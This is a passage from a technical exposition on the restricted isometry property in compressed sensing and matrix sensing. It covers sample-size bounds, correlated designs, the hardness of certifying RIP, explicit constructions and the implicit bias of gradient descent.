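With k = 5, d = 1,000 and δ = 0.5, the supports contribute 31.5 to the exponent and the directions 11.0. The bound then requires about 3,700 measurements to reduce the failure probability to 1%. This is more than the number of unknowns, so the bound is useless here. With d = 1,000,000, it requires about 6,300 measurements, only 72% more for 1,000 times as many unknowns.

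No other design can improve on this growth in k and d by more than a constant factor. Baraniuk and colleagues derive this from Garnaev and Gluskin's theorem on how small the intersection of the ℓ1 ball with a subspace of given dimension can be. They also note that their proof of restricted isometry works for signals sparse in any fixed orthonormal basis, such as a Fourier basis. The only change is to place the nets in the subspaces spanned by k basis vectors.

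### The exact limit for fixed sparsity

In August 2026, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme principal minors of Wishart and deformed GOE matrices*, found the exact limit of the constant when k stays fixed and d grows. If n/log d approaches a positive number β, then δₖ for a Gaussian design approaches λ − 1, where λ is the solution above 1 of

λ − log λ − 1 = 2k/β.

The probability that δₖ ≤ δ therefore tends to 1 if β is above 2k/(δ − log(1 + δ)), and to 0 if β is below this value.

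A rough count gives the same threshold. There are about d^k supports, and each contains a vector whose squared length grows by a factor of 1 + δ with probability roughly exp(−(n/2)(δ − log(1 + δ))). As n increases, the expected number of such supports changes from large to small where k log d = (n/2)(δ − log(1 + δ)). Counting directions within each support adds a term k log 9, which doesn't affect the limit because it stays fixed while k log d grows.

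The union bound proves only that having more measurements than the threshold is enough. To prove that having fewer is not, Dong and colleagues considered the k × k Gram matrices from all choices of k columns. As d grows, these matrices fill out a fixed convex set, so some choice of columns comes close to the most distorted matrix in that set. For Gaussian entries, this matrix stretches a vector rather than shrinking one, because a chi-square variable is more likely to be above its mean by a given large fraction than below it by the same fraction.

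For small δ the threshold is close to 4k log d/δ². The table gives the number of measurements per unit of k log d.

| δ | Exact threshold for n/(k log d) | Approximation 4/δ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 11.6 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 21.2 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 426 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 40,266 | 40,000 |

The guarantee for recovering k-sparse vectors by ℓ1 minimisation requires δ₂ₖ below 0.707. Going from order k to order 2k doubles the number of Gaussian measurements that suffice, to about 23.2 k log d. For k = 5 and d = 1,000 this formula gives about 800, although the theorem behind it concerns the limit of large d. If the guarantee required δ₂ₖ = 0.01 instead, recovery would take roughly 3,500 times as many measurements.

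### Low-rank matrices

In *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery*, Candès and Plan (2009) adapted the proof to matrix sensing. If all entries of the measurement matrices Aᵢ are independent standard normals, then for a fixed M with Frobenius norm 1, n‖𝒜(M)‖² is again a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom, so the inequality for one vector still applies. The net has to change because low-rank matrices, unlike sparse vectors, do not all lie in a finite collection of low-dimensional subspaces.

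They wrote M as UDVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. U and V are d × r matrices with orthonormal columns, and D is a diagonal matrix containing the singular values. With a net of spacing ε/3 for each factor, the nets for U and V have at most (9/ε)^(dr) points each, and the net for D has at most (9/ε)^r. Replacing the three factors one at a time moves the product by at most ε, so the combined net has at most

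(9/ε)^((2d+1)r)

points. For d = 100 and r = 2 the exponent is 402, close to the 396 numbers that describe such a matrix.

Candès and Plan then extend the bound from the net to all rank-r matrices. The difference between such a matrix and its nearest net point can have rank 2r, so they split it into two perpendicular pieces of rank r, which requires the net spacing to be smaller by a factor of √2. They conclude that n of order dr suffices for any fixed δ.

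Since this net also becomes finer as δ shrinks, its sample size is of order dr log(1/δ)/δ². A net of fixed spacing removes the logarithm here too. Write M = UC, with C = DVᵀ. For a fixed U, the matrices UC form a space of dimension dr, in which a net of 9^(dr) points is enough, as in the sparse case. Choose these spaces from a net of at most 12^(dr) matrices with orthonormal columns, so that some Ū in it has every column within 1/4 of the corresponding column of U. Then

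‖𝒜(UC)‖² − ‖𝒜(ŪC)‖² = ⟨𝒜((U − Ū)C), 𝒜((U + Ū)C)⟩.

The two matrices on the right are perpendicular, and every combination of them has rank at most r, because it is a d × r matrix times C. Their Frobenius norms are at most 1/4 and 2, so the inner-product lemma bounds the right-hand side by δᵣ/2. It follows that δᵣ is at most twice the largest distortion on the chosen spaces, and hence at most four times the largest distortion on 108^(dr) fixed matrices. The union bound now gives

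n ≥ C dr/δ².

The number of measurements needed has no factor of log d, unlike in the sparse case. Recht and colleagues' earlier theorem included one, which Candès and Plan removed. They also showed that choosing other measurements cannot reduce the number by much. The matrices whose non-zero entries all lie in the first r rows form a space of dimension dr, so with fewer than dr measurements some non-zero matrix of rank at most r has all its measurements equal to zero.

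Unique recovery needs slightly more measurements. For fixed U and V, the matrices UAᵀ − BVᵀ, with A and B any d × r matrices, form a space of dimension r(2d − r). If n is smaller than this, some non-zero matrix in the space has measurements that are all zero, so the corresponding UAᵀ and BVᵀ are different matrices of rank at most r with the same measurements. For d = 100 and r = 2, recovering every rank-2 matrix therefore takes at least 396 measurements, compared with 10,000 to read every entry.

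The Gaussian guarantee has the same order as r(2d − r), which lies between dr and 2dr, but its constant is large. With δ = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the guarantee based on the original net needs about 143,000 measurements for this example. When r = 2, the bound falls below d² only for d above about 1,400. The theorem is therefore useful for predicting how the sample size grows, but not for choosing n at d = 100.

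### The price of a small constant

Theorems about gradient descent often require a δ that shrinks as the problem gets harder, so the factor 1/δ² can dominate the sample size. *A Validation Approach to Over-parameterized Matrix and Image Recovery* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) requires the δ of order 2r to be at most c/(κ²√r), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of M* and c is a small number. Substituting this into dr/δ² gives a sample size of order κ⁴dr². For r = 2 and κ = 3, this is 162 times dr, before counting the factor 1/c². Ding and colleagues describe the need for δ below 1/√r as a long-standing technical question and attribute it to the analysis of the first few iterations.

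A more extreme case comes from Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Benefits of Weight Normalization for Overparameterized Matrix Sensing*. Their theorem covers a method that trains the directions and magnitudes of the factor separately, with a search rank R above the true rank r. It requires δ of order (R − r)⁶/(κ²d³R⁴r). By their own calculation, Gaussian measurements achieve this when n is of order

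κ⁴d⁷R⁹r²/(R − r)¹².

Even in the most favourable case, with r = 1 and R close to d, the theorem requires a sample size of order κ⁴d⁴. But d² linearly independent measurements determine any d × d matrix through linear equations. The theorem still describes how fast the method converges, but it does not show that low rank reduces the number of measurements needed.

### Other independent entries

The proofs use the Gaussian distribution only to establish the inequality for one vector. Baraniuk and colleagues note that entries equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability satisfy it with the same c(ε). So do entries that are 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 otherwise, and applying a design with these entries takes less computation. More generally, *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* proves the k log(d/k)/δ² rate for all independent sub-Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance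 1, with a constant that depends on the distribution. Sub-Gaussian means that the tails decay at least as fast as those of some normal distribution.

Sub-exponential entries may have heavier tails, whose probability decays only exponentially in the size of the entry. *Restricted Eigenvalue Properties for Correlated Gaussian Designs* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2010) states that a sample size of order k log²(d/k) is known to suffice for these entries.

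### Correlated features

Independent entries suit compressed sensing, where an engineer can choose the measurements. In most regression problems, the features are observed rather than chosen, so they may not be independent. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of predicting heart disease from diet and exercise, which are likely to be correlated.

Suppose each row of X is an independent Gaussian vector with covariance matrix Σ, and every pair of features has correlation ρ. Then Σ has ones on its diagonal and ρ everywhere else. For any k features, the corresponding block of Σ has the eigenvalue 1 + (k − 1)ρ in the direction where all k entries are equal, and 1 − ρ in every perpendicular direction. As n grows, the Gram matrix of those features approaches this block. More data therefore cannot remove the distortion. Even after the best rescaling of the design, the RIP constant of order k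 approaches

(largest − smallest)/(largest + smallest) = kρ/(2 + (k − 2)ρ).

For ρ = 0.5 and k = 10, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 5.5, and the restricted isometry constant is 0.83. At order 2k with the same ρ, the constant is k/(k + 1), which exceeds the sharp recovery threshold of 0.707 for every k ≥ 3. When k = 3, one of Cai and Zhang's sharp conditions still holds at a higher order, but when k ≥ 4 none of them holds, even with unlimited data.

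Correlations that fade with distance are less of a problem. If features i and j have correlation a^|i−j|, as in a simple time series, all eigenvalues of Σ lie between (1 − a)/(1 + a) and (1 + a)/(1 − a) for every d. With a = 0.5 they lie between 1/3 and 3, and the rescaled constant stays below 0.8 at every order, which is still too large for many of the theorems.

Yet ℓ1 methods often work well on correlated features. In the equal-correlation example, for any vector v,

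vᵀΣv = (1 − ρ)‖v‖² + ρ(Σⱼvⱼ)² ≥ (1 − ρ)‖v‖².

The RIP fails because the design stretches vectors with many entries of the same sign. Two different signals are hard to tell apart when a design shrinks the difference between them, but this design leaves every vector with at least 1 − ρ times its original squared length.

### The restricted eigenvalue condition

The restricted eigenvalue condition keeps only the lower half of the RIP, but applies it to vectors that are nearly sparse as well as to exactly sparse ones. Let α ≥ 1 and γ > 0. A design satisfies the condition of order k if

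‖Xv‖²/n ≥ γ²‖v‖²

for every set S of k positions and every v with ‖v_Sᶜ‖₁ ≤ α‖v_S‖₁. These vectors form a cone, whose members may have many small entries outside S as long as their total size is limited. With α = 1, the condition keeps every non-zero null-space vector out of the cone, which is exactly the null space property. *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* (2010) notes that the RIP in turn implies the restricted eigenvalue condition.

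Raskutti and colleagues proved that Gaussian designs satisfy it under very general correlation. Let s be the largest standard deviation of any feature. With a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in n,

‖Xv‖/√n ≥ ¼‖Σ^(1/2)v‖ − 9s √(log d/n) ‖v‖₁ for every v,

where ‖Σ^(1/2)v‖² = vᵀΣv is the average of ⟨x, v⟩² over fresh inputs.

Their proof first bounds the expected minimum of ‖Xv‖ over all v with ‖Σ^(1/2)v‖ = 1 and ‖v‖₁ ≤ t. By Gordon's inequality, a standard tool for comparing Gaussian processes, this is at least the expected length of an n-dimensional standard normal vector, roughly √n, minus the expected maximum of ⟨h, v⟩, where h has covariance Σ. That maximum is at most t times the largest |hⱼ|, whose expectation is at most 3s√(log d). This bound depends only on the features' individual variances, so correlation between the features does not increase it. The rest of the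 proof shows that the minimum stays close to its expectation, then extends the bound to all values of t at once.

To derive the restricted eigenvalue condition, suppose that ‖Σ^(1/2)v‖ ≥ γ₀‖v‖ on the cone. Every v in the cone also satisfies ‖v‖₁ ≤ (1 + α)√k‖v‖. Substituting both gives

‖Xv‖/√n ≥ (γ₀/4 − 9(1 + α)s √(k log d/n)) ‖v‖.

If n ≥ (72(1 + α)s/γ₀)² k log d, the bracket is at least γ₀/8, so the design satisfies the condition with γ = γ₀/8. The required sample size is again of order k log d. For equal correlation, γ₀ = √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, s = 1 and α = 3, the constant in front of k log d is about 166,000. Raskutti and colleagues did not try to optimise this constant.

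The result can hold even when Σ has a large null space, because only vectors in the cone matter. For example, Σ can be the sample covariance of an earlier Gaussian data set with n examples and d features, where n < d. Its null space then has dimension at least d − n, but a new design drawn with this covariance still satisfies the condition with high probability.

An earlier result of van de Geer and Bühlmann also allowed correlation but needed n of order k² log d, because it compared the sample and true covariances entry by entry. Later work by Zhou and by Rudelson and Zhou extended the guarantee to correlated sub-Gaussian designs. *Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression* (2026) still uses the Gaussian version for covariances whose eigenvalues lie between 1/M and M, which gives γ = 1/(8√M).

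### From the condition to the lasso

The lasso is the most widely used ℓ1 method for noisy labels. It chooses the w that minimises

‖y − Xw‖²/(2n) + λ‖w‖₁,

where a larger λ favours sparser solutions. The restricted eigenvalue condition with α = 3 is enough to bound its error. Let ξ be the vector of label noise, let S contain the non-zero positions of w*, and let h = ŵ − w*. Choose λ at least twice as large as every entry of Xᵀξ/n in absolute value. With independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², this takes λ of order σ√(log d/n).

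Because ŵ minimises the objective, its value there is no larger than at w*. Expanding both sides gives

‖Xh‖²/(2n) ≤ (λ/2)‖h‖₁ + λ(‖h_S‖₁ − ‖h_Sᶜ‖₁) = (3λ/2)‖h_S‖₁ − (λ/2)‖h_Sᶜ‖₁.

The left side cannot be negative, so ‖h_Sᶜ‖₁ ≤ 3‖h_S‖₁ and the error lies in the cone. The restricted eigenvalue condition therefore applies to h. Combining it with ‖h_S‖₁ ≤ √k‖h‖ gives γ²‖h‖² ≤ 3λ√k‖h‖, and hence

‖h‖² ≤ 9λ²k/γ⁴,

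which is of order σ²k log d/n for fixed γ. This is the same rate as the RIP gives for the Dantzig selector, and it matches the minimax rate up to constants when k is a small enough power of d.

For correlated inputs the test error is ‖Σ^(1/2)h‖², not ‖h‖², and it can be much larger when the entries of h have the same sign. Raskutti and colleagues' inequality covers this as well. Rearranged, it reads

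‖Σ^(1/2)h‖ ≤ 4‖Xh‖/√n + 36s √(log d/n) ‖h‖₁.

The steps above show that ‖Xh‖/√n is at most 3λ√k/γ and ‖h‖₁ is at most 12λk/γ². At the sample size required earlier, each term on the right is at most 12λ√k/γ, so the test error is at most 576λ²k/γ², which is again of order σ²k log d/n. The lasso therefore predicts well on new data from the equal-correlation design, even though that design's RIP constant stays large for every n.

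## Checking a design, building one, and the gap to observed thresholds

With enough measurements, most Gaussian draws have the RIP, but a particular draw may lack it, and real features may not resemble a Gaussian draw. It would therefore be useful to compute δₖ from X. The direct method, which examines every set of k columns, takes too long unless d or k is small. Faster methods search locally for a badly distorted set. Bah and Tanner (2010) explain in *Improved Bounds on Restricted Isometry Constants for Gaussian Matrices* that these searches give only lower bounds on the constant, so they can rule out the RIP but cannot confirm it. For this reason, theorists usually assume the RIP or prove it for a random ensemble.

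### Arbitrary designs

A fast algorithm for the general problem is unlikely to exist. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), though nobody has proved it.

Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a matrix has a set of k or fewer linearly dependent columns. They and Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, independently used this problem to show that testing for the RIP is NP-hard. The reduction divides an integer matrix by a number large enough that the result stretches no vector, so only the lower bound in the RIP can fail. If k columns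 are dependent, some k-sparse vector maps to zero and δₖ is at least 1. If no k columns are dependent, the Gram matrix of any k of the original integer columns has a positive integer determinant, which is at least 1. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and these are bounded above, so the smallest is still greater than some computable ε > 0 after rescaling. A test for the RIP with constant 1 − ε would therefore determine whether k columns are dependent.

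This argument is limited because ε is exponentially small, and nobody needs to test for a constant that close to 1. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (Weed, 2017) removed this limitation, again assuming only P ≠ NP. For every δ between 0 and 1, there are factors λ₁ and λ₂ above 1 for which it is NP-hard to distinguish designs that have the RIP of order k with constant δ from designs that lack it even at the lower order k/λ₁ with the looser constant λ₂δ.

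Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that the null space property, the exact condition for ℓ1 recovery, is also NP-hard to evaluate, so switching to it does not avoid the hardness.

### Random designs

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a Gaussian draw might be easier to check than a matrix built to encode a hard problem. *Average-case hardness of RIP certification* (Wang, Berthet and Plan, 2016) defines a certifier as a test that never passes a design without the RIP and passes at least two thirds of random draws. Such a test would be enough in practice, because an engineer could keep drawing designs until one passed.

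A polynomial-time certifier exists when n is above a constant times k² log d/δ², though random designs already have the RIP when n is about k log d/δ². For any α < 1, no polynomial-time certifier works throughout the range where n is well above k^(1+α) log d/δ², assuming that dense subgraphs are hard to detect in random graphs. The assumption concerns a graph on m vertices where each pair is joined with probability 1/2, except that a hidden group has more connections than chance would give. It states that no polynomial-time test reliably detects the group if its size is below m^(1/2−c) for some fixed c > 0. The hard cases in the proof all have δ shrinking to zero.

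*The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) covers every fixed δ between 0 and 1. It estimates the necessary running time as d raised to the power k²/n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. An existing algorithm by Koiran and Zouzias matches this estimate. With n = 10,000 and k = 500, it corresponds to searching sets of about 25 columns instead of 500, which is much faster but still infeasible.

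Their argument compares a Gaussian design with one built to send a hidden sparse vector nearly to zero. Any certifier could tell the two apart. They proved that low-degree polynomials in the entries of the design cannot distinguish them. If the low-degree conjecture holds, no other fast algorithm can either.

That last step is now weaker. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version of the conjecture for slower algorithms, and Mao's *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (July 2026) refuted the standard polynomial-time version. Mao built random graphs that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish from uniformly random ones, although a simple rank computation can, even after some noise is added. The construction relies on error-correcting codes and does not provide a faster certifier for the RIP. Ding and colleagues had used an informal conjecture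 about "natural" problems, and had noted that the formal version did not quite cover theirs. Their result about low-degree polynomials does not depend on any conjecture, but it is weaker evidence about all algorithms than it seemed in 2020.

### Coherence

The certifier that works at n of order k² log d uses only pairs of columns. Scale every column of X to length √n, so that the Gram matrix G = XᵀX/n has ones on its diagonal. The coherence μ is the largest absolute value among its other entries gᵢⱼ. For any k-sparse v,

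|‖Xv‖²/n − ‖v‖²| = |Σᵢ≠ⱼ vᵢvⱼgᵢⱼ| ≤ μ(‖v‖₁² − ‖v‖²) ≤ (k − 1)μ‖v‖²,

where the last step uses ‖v‖₁² ≤ k‖v‖². Hence

δₖ ≤ (k − 1)μ.

For d = 1,000 this takes 499,500 inner products, which a laptop computes in a moment. The bound is exact if some k columns all have inner product μ with one another.

Unfortunately, μ cannot be very small when d is larger than n. G has trace d and at most n non-zero eigenvalues, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its squared entries sum to at least d²/n. The diagonal accounts for d of this. Averaging the rest over the d(d − 1) other entries gives the Welch bound,

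μ² ≥ (d − n)/(n(d − 1)),

which is close to 1/n when d is much larger than n. Keeping (k − 1)μ below a fixed δ therefore limits k to about δ√n, however cleverly one chooses the design.

Gaussian designs do worse than this limit, because their largest inner product is about 2√(log d/n). With n = 200 and d = 1,000, a typical coherence is 0.33, whereas the Welch bound is 0.063. The coherence μ certifies recovery through δ₂ₖ < 0.707 only if (2k − 1)μ is below 0.707. The Gaussian design meets this condition only for k = 1, while a design that attained the Welch bound would meet it up to k = 6.

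### Explicit designs

If nobody can certify a random design, we can instead construct one explicitly and prove that it has the RIP. Terence Tao posed this as an open problem in 2007. The entries must be computable in polynomial time without randomness, and k should grow as a power of n with an exponent as close to 1 as possible. Random designs achieve linear growth up to logarithmic factors.

Constructions from number theory give k of order √n. For an odd prime p, each pair (a, b) of integers from 0 to p − 1 gives one column, with entries exp(2πi(ax² + bx)/p)/√p for x from 0 to p − 1. Two different columns have an inner product of size 0 or 1/√p. For p = 101 this gives 10,201 columns of length 101 with coherence 0.0995, barely above the Welch bound of 0.0990. Proving restricted isometry for k of larger order requires more than adding up the sizes of the inner products.

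Bourgain, Dilworth and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit Constructions of RIP Matrices and Related Problems*, were the first to do so. They kept the same kind of columns but restricted a and b to carefully chosen sets. The inner products are complex numbers of equal size pointing in different directions, and results from additive combinatorics show that they partly cancel when summed over large groups of columns. This raised the exponent only minutely above 1/2. Kümmerle and Mixon (2026), in *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3−o(1))*, where m is the number of measurements, put it at 1/2 + 5.5 × 10⁻²⁸. Ford, Kutzarova and Shakan, in *Explicit RIP Matrices*, report a value of 2 × 10⁻²² for a related parameter, which would make the gain 5 × 10⁻²³. They raised the gain to 8.15 × 10⁻⁸. Even so, n^(8.15 × 10⁻⁸) reaches 2 only when n has about 3.7 million digits.

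In November 2026 Kümmerle and Mixon reached k = n^(2/3−o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. They dropped the requirement of low coherence and used columns whose inner products come in two sizes, about n^(−1/3) and about n^(−2/3). The small inner products add at most k·n^(−2/3) to δₖ, by the same row-sum argument as before. To bound the contribution of the large ones, they drew a graph with one vertex per column and an edge between any two columns whose inner product is large. If every set of s ≤ k vertices contains at most about s^(3/2) edges, the large inner products add at most about n^(−1/3)√k log k. Both contributions tend to zero when k is slightly below n^(2/3).

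The graph comes from finite geometry. Its vertices are points with four coordinates modulo a prime p, and an edge joins two points when their difference (x, y, z, r) satisfies x² + y² + z² = r² modulo p. This gives n ≈ p³ measurements. The full graph has p⁴ vertices and some dense spots, but a theorem by Joshua Zahl shows that, for sets of up to p² points, every dense spot involves lines or pairs of conics. Kümmerle and Mixon therefore kept only points on a few shifted copies of a cubic surface, which meets any line in at most three points and any conic in at most six. For p = 103, the design has about 1.08 million rows, and its largest inner product is 0.0097, ten times 1/√n.

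The result is asymptotic. The proof sets k to p²/(log p)⁶, which is 1 for p = 103 and stays above √n only once n reaches about 10⁶⁰. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved the main theorem in one attempt, and the two mathematicians then worked out why the method succeeds and how far it can go. The proof checker Lean has verified all the results except the running time of the construction.

The stopping point applies to every argument that ignores the signs of the inner products. Let H be G with zeros on the diagonal and every other entry replaced by its absolute value. Let Δₖ be the largest spectral norm of any block of H formed from k columns and the same k rows. Since δₖ ≤ Δₖ, and removing signs discards everything else, such an argument can at best bound Δₖ. Three facts limit how small that can be:

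- By the calculation behind the Welch bound, the squared entries in an average row of H sum to at least d/n − 1.
- The k − 1 largest entries in a row have squares summing to at most Δₖ², so each remaining entry is at most Δₖ/√(k − 1).
- The average off-diagonal entry of H is at most Δₖ/(k − 1), because the entries of a k × k block sum to at most kΔₖ.

Together they give

d/n − 1 ≤ Δₖ² (1 + (d − 1)/(k − 1)^(3/2)).

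When d is much larger than n, Δₖ can be small only if k is well below n^(2/3). The earlier √n limit came from the row-sum bound, although researchers had long blamed it on ignoring the signs of the inner products. Using the signs would not improve the new design, because its large inner products alone force δₖ to be at least μ√(k − 1) as long as this bound is below 1. Finding an explicit design with an exponent above 2/3 remains an open problem.

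### What ℓ1 minimisation achieves on Gaussian data

Proving the RIP for a Gaussian ensemble avoids the problem of certification, but the resulting guarantees are far too cautious. David Donoho and Jared Tanner calculated when ℓ1 minimisation succeeds on noiseless Gaussian data by studying how random projections affect the faces of a high-dimensional polytope. As n, d and k grow in fixed proportion, the probability of recovering a typical k-sparse vector jumps from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at a sharp boundary, the phase transition. For very sparse vectors, according to Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, the boundary lies at roughly

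n = 2k log(d/n).

For k = 5 and d = 1,000, this gives about 34 measurements, compared with about 800 from the formula for Gaussian designs with δ₂ₖ below 0.707.

Blanchard and colleagues also derived bounds on the extreme eigenvalues of Gaussian submatrices when k is proportional to n. The RIP entry in the table below comes from combining these bounds with the sharp threshold of 0.707 and rescaling the design as favourably as possible. The table applies the large-size limits to n = 1,000 and d = 2,000, except in the first row, which uses a typical coherence of 0.16.

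| Basis for the claim | Largest k |
|---|---|
| Coherence of a typical Gaussian draw | 2 |
| RIP of order 2k | about 11 |
| Polytope analysis, all k-sparse vectors at once | about 89 |
| Phase transition for a typical k-sparse vector | about 385 |

Part of the gap arises because RIP guarantees cover every k-sparse vector, while the phase transition covers only typical ones. But the polytope analysis also covers every k-sparse vector, for values of k eight times as large. Loose estimates of the RIP constant cannot explain much of this eightfold difference. Bah and Tanner's refined bounds were at most 1.57 times the distortions that local searches found in designs with n = 400. Since the constant grows roughly as √k, tighter bounds could raise k by a factor of at most about 2.5.

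Most of the loss comes from the condition, which is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. With n = 200, d = 1,000 and k = 5, the limit formula for Gaussian designs gives a δ₁₀ of about 1.7, far above any recovery threshold. Yet ℓ1 minimisation almost always recovers a 5-sparse vector here, because 200 measurements is nearly six times the 34 at the phase transition. The constant is large because the design stretches some sparse vectors, which does not make them harder to tell apart. Blanchard and colleagues therefore bounded stretching and shrinking separately. This improved the guarantees, but they remained "dramatically weaker" than the polytope results.

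They nevertheless saw good reasons to keep using the RIP. The polytope calculation applies to one algorithm on noiseless, exactly sparse data, while the RIP also handles noise and approximate sparsity and works for many algorithms and designs.

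## Gradient descent in matrix sensing (2017 to 2021)

The RIP applies to many algorithms. One of them, gradient descent on a factor of the unknown matrix, does not explicitly minimise any norm. The candidate matrix is M = UUᵀ, where U has d rows and R columns, and training adjusts the entries of U. When R = d, the rank of M is unrestricted, but M is always positive semidefinite (symmetric with no negative eigenvalues). The early theory therefore assumes that M* is also positive semidefinite and uses symmetric measurement matrices. The nuclear norm of a positive semidefinite matrix is its trace.

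### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) took 300 random measurements of a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2, fewer than the 1,275 independent entries in a symmetric matrix of that size. Gradient descent on a 50 × 50 factor U, started near zero with small steps, still recovered the matrix closely. The solution also had almost the smallest nuclear norm of any perfect fit. The same bias towards low nuclear norm appeared with only 25 measurements, too few to recover the matrix.

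"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" conjectured a general result about gradient descent as the starting point shrinks to zero and the steps become infinitesimal. If the limit fits the data exactly, it has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite matrices that do. The conjecture requires a full-rank starting point but does not assume that a low-rank matrix produced the data.

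Their largest test used about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, with two separate factors because the matrix is not symmetric.

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit nuclear-norm minimisation | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Gunasekar and colleagues also ran an exhaustive search over 3 × 3 matrix completion problems, with 15 patterns of four observations and 10,000 combinations of values for each. From small initialisations, nearly all solutions had close to the minimal nuclear norm, and numerical error could explain the exceptions. On the film data, however, the factorised method's solution had a nuclear norm 6% above the minimum and a lower test error than the minimum-norm solution. They acknowledged that the conjecture might need weakening to allow for such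 gaps.

### A proof for commuting measurements

They proved the conjecture when the measurement matrices commute, meaning that AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair. Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d. If training starts at U = αI, then M keeps these eigenvectors throughout, and its eigenvalue along vⱼ is

mⱼ = α² exp(2 Σᵢ sᵢaᵢⱼ).

Here aᵢⱼ is the eigenvalue of Aᵢ along vⱼ, and sᵢ is a running total of the i-th residual, the gap between the label and the prediction. Now let N = Σᵢ sᵢAᵢ / ln(1/α). Taking logarithms shows that the eigenvalue of N along vⱼ is

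1 + ln mⱼ / (2 ln(1/α)).

As α tends to zero, the eigenvalue of N tends to 1 in every direction where mⱼ has a positive limit. Where mⱼ tends to zero, log mⱼ is negative, so the eigenvalue is below 1.

Let M̂ be the limit of training and M′ any other positive semidefinite perfect fit. Because N is a combination of measurement matrices, it has the same inner product with both. In the limit, therefore,

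trace(M′) ≥ ⟨N, M′⟩ = ⟨N, M̂⟩ = trace(M̂).

The inequality holds because no eigenvalue of N exceeds 1, and the last equality holds because N has eigenvalue 1 wherever M̂ is non-zero. So M̂ has the smallest nuclear norm. The proof depends only on the running totals of the residuals, so it also covers training on a changing subset of the measurements.

Diagonal matrices always commute, and for them the theorem is about vectors: training u with w = u⊙u, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, leads to the non-negative w with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those that fit the data perfectly. Random Gaussian matrices do not commute, so the formula for mⱼ fails. Moving M a little along A₁, A₂, −A₁ and −A₂ in turn no longer returns it to its starting point, and enough such loops could steer it to almost any positive semidefinite matrix. Gunasekar and colleagues expected real residuals to vary too smoothly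 for this to matter, and their numerical tests supported this, but they had no proof.

### Low norm or low rank

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) disproved the general conjecture in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* with a 4 × 4 symmetric matrix. The observed entries are 1 in position (1, 3) and 100 in positions (1, 4) and (2, 3), with the same values in the mirrored positions. The completion vvᵀ with v = (1, 100, 1, 100) has rank 1 and nuclear norm 20,002, while another completion has rank 2 and nuclear norm 400. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, converges to the rank-1 matrix when the initialisation is infinitesimal.

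Other work suggested that gradient descent has a bias towards low-rank solutions. In experiments with few observations, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) found that factorised models consistently outperformed nuclear-norm minimisation. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) describes completion problems in which, with probability at least one half, every norm of the solution grows towards infinity while its rank falls towards the minimum. In a related model of sequence data, *Bilinear Sequence Regression* (2024) reports a range of sample sizes at which gradient descent from a small initialisation recovers the signal but the minimum-nuclear-norm estimator does not. The review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) concludes that this bias is best viewed as a heuristic for minimising rank.

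These completion problems lack the RIP, because a matrix whose only non-zero entry is unobserved has rank 1 but all its measurements are zero. When the RIP holds with a small enough constant, the true matrix is both the only perfect fit of rank at most r and the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. A bias towards low rank and a bias towards small nuclear norm then lead to the same answer, so a proof does not have to establish which description is correct.

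### One step of training

Yuanzhi Li, Tengyu Ma and Hongyang Zhang proved that gradient descent finds this answer, in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*. Let 𝒜ᵀ be the adjoint (transpose) of the sensing operator, which turns a list of n numbers back into a weighted sum of the measurement matrices. Applying 𝒜 and then 𝒜ᵀ to a matrix Q gives

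𝒜ᵀ𝒜(Q) = (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, Q⟩ Aᵢ.

Take the training loss to be ‖𝒜(UUᵀ − M*)‖²/4, where the factor 1/4 only removes a constant from the gradient. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies U by a matrix close to the identity:

U ← (I − ηD)U, with D = 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(UUᵀ − M*).

With unlimited Gaussian data, 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(Q) would equal Q for every symmetric Q, and D would be UUᵀ − M*. This is the population gradient step. Starting from U = αI, it acts separately on each eigenvector of M*. If the eigenvalue of M* is μ and the corresponding singular value of U is u, the step is

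u ← u + η(μ − u²)u.

A direction with μ > 0 grows until u² = μ. A direction with μ = 0 only shrinks, because nothing pushes it up.

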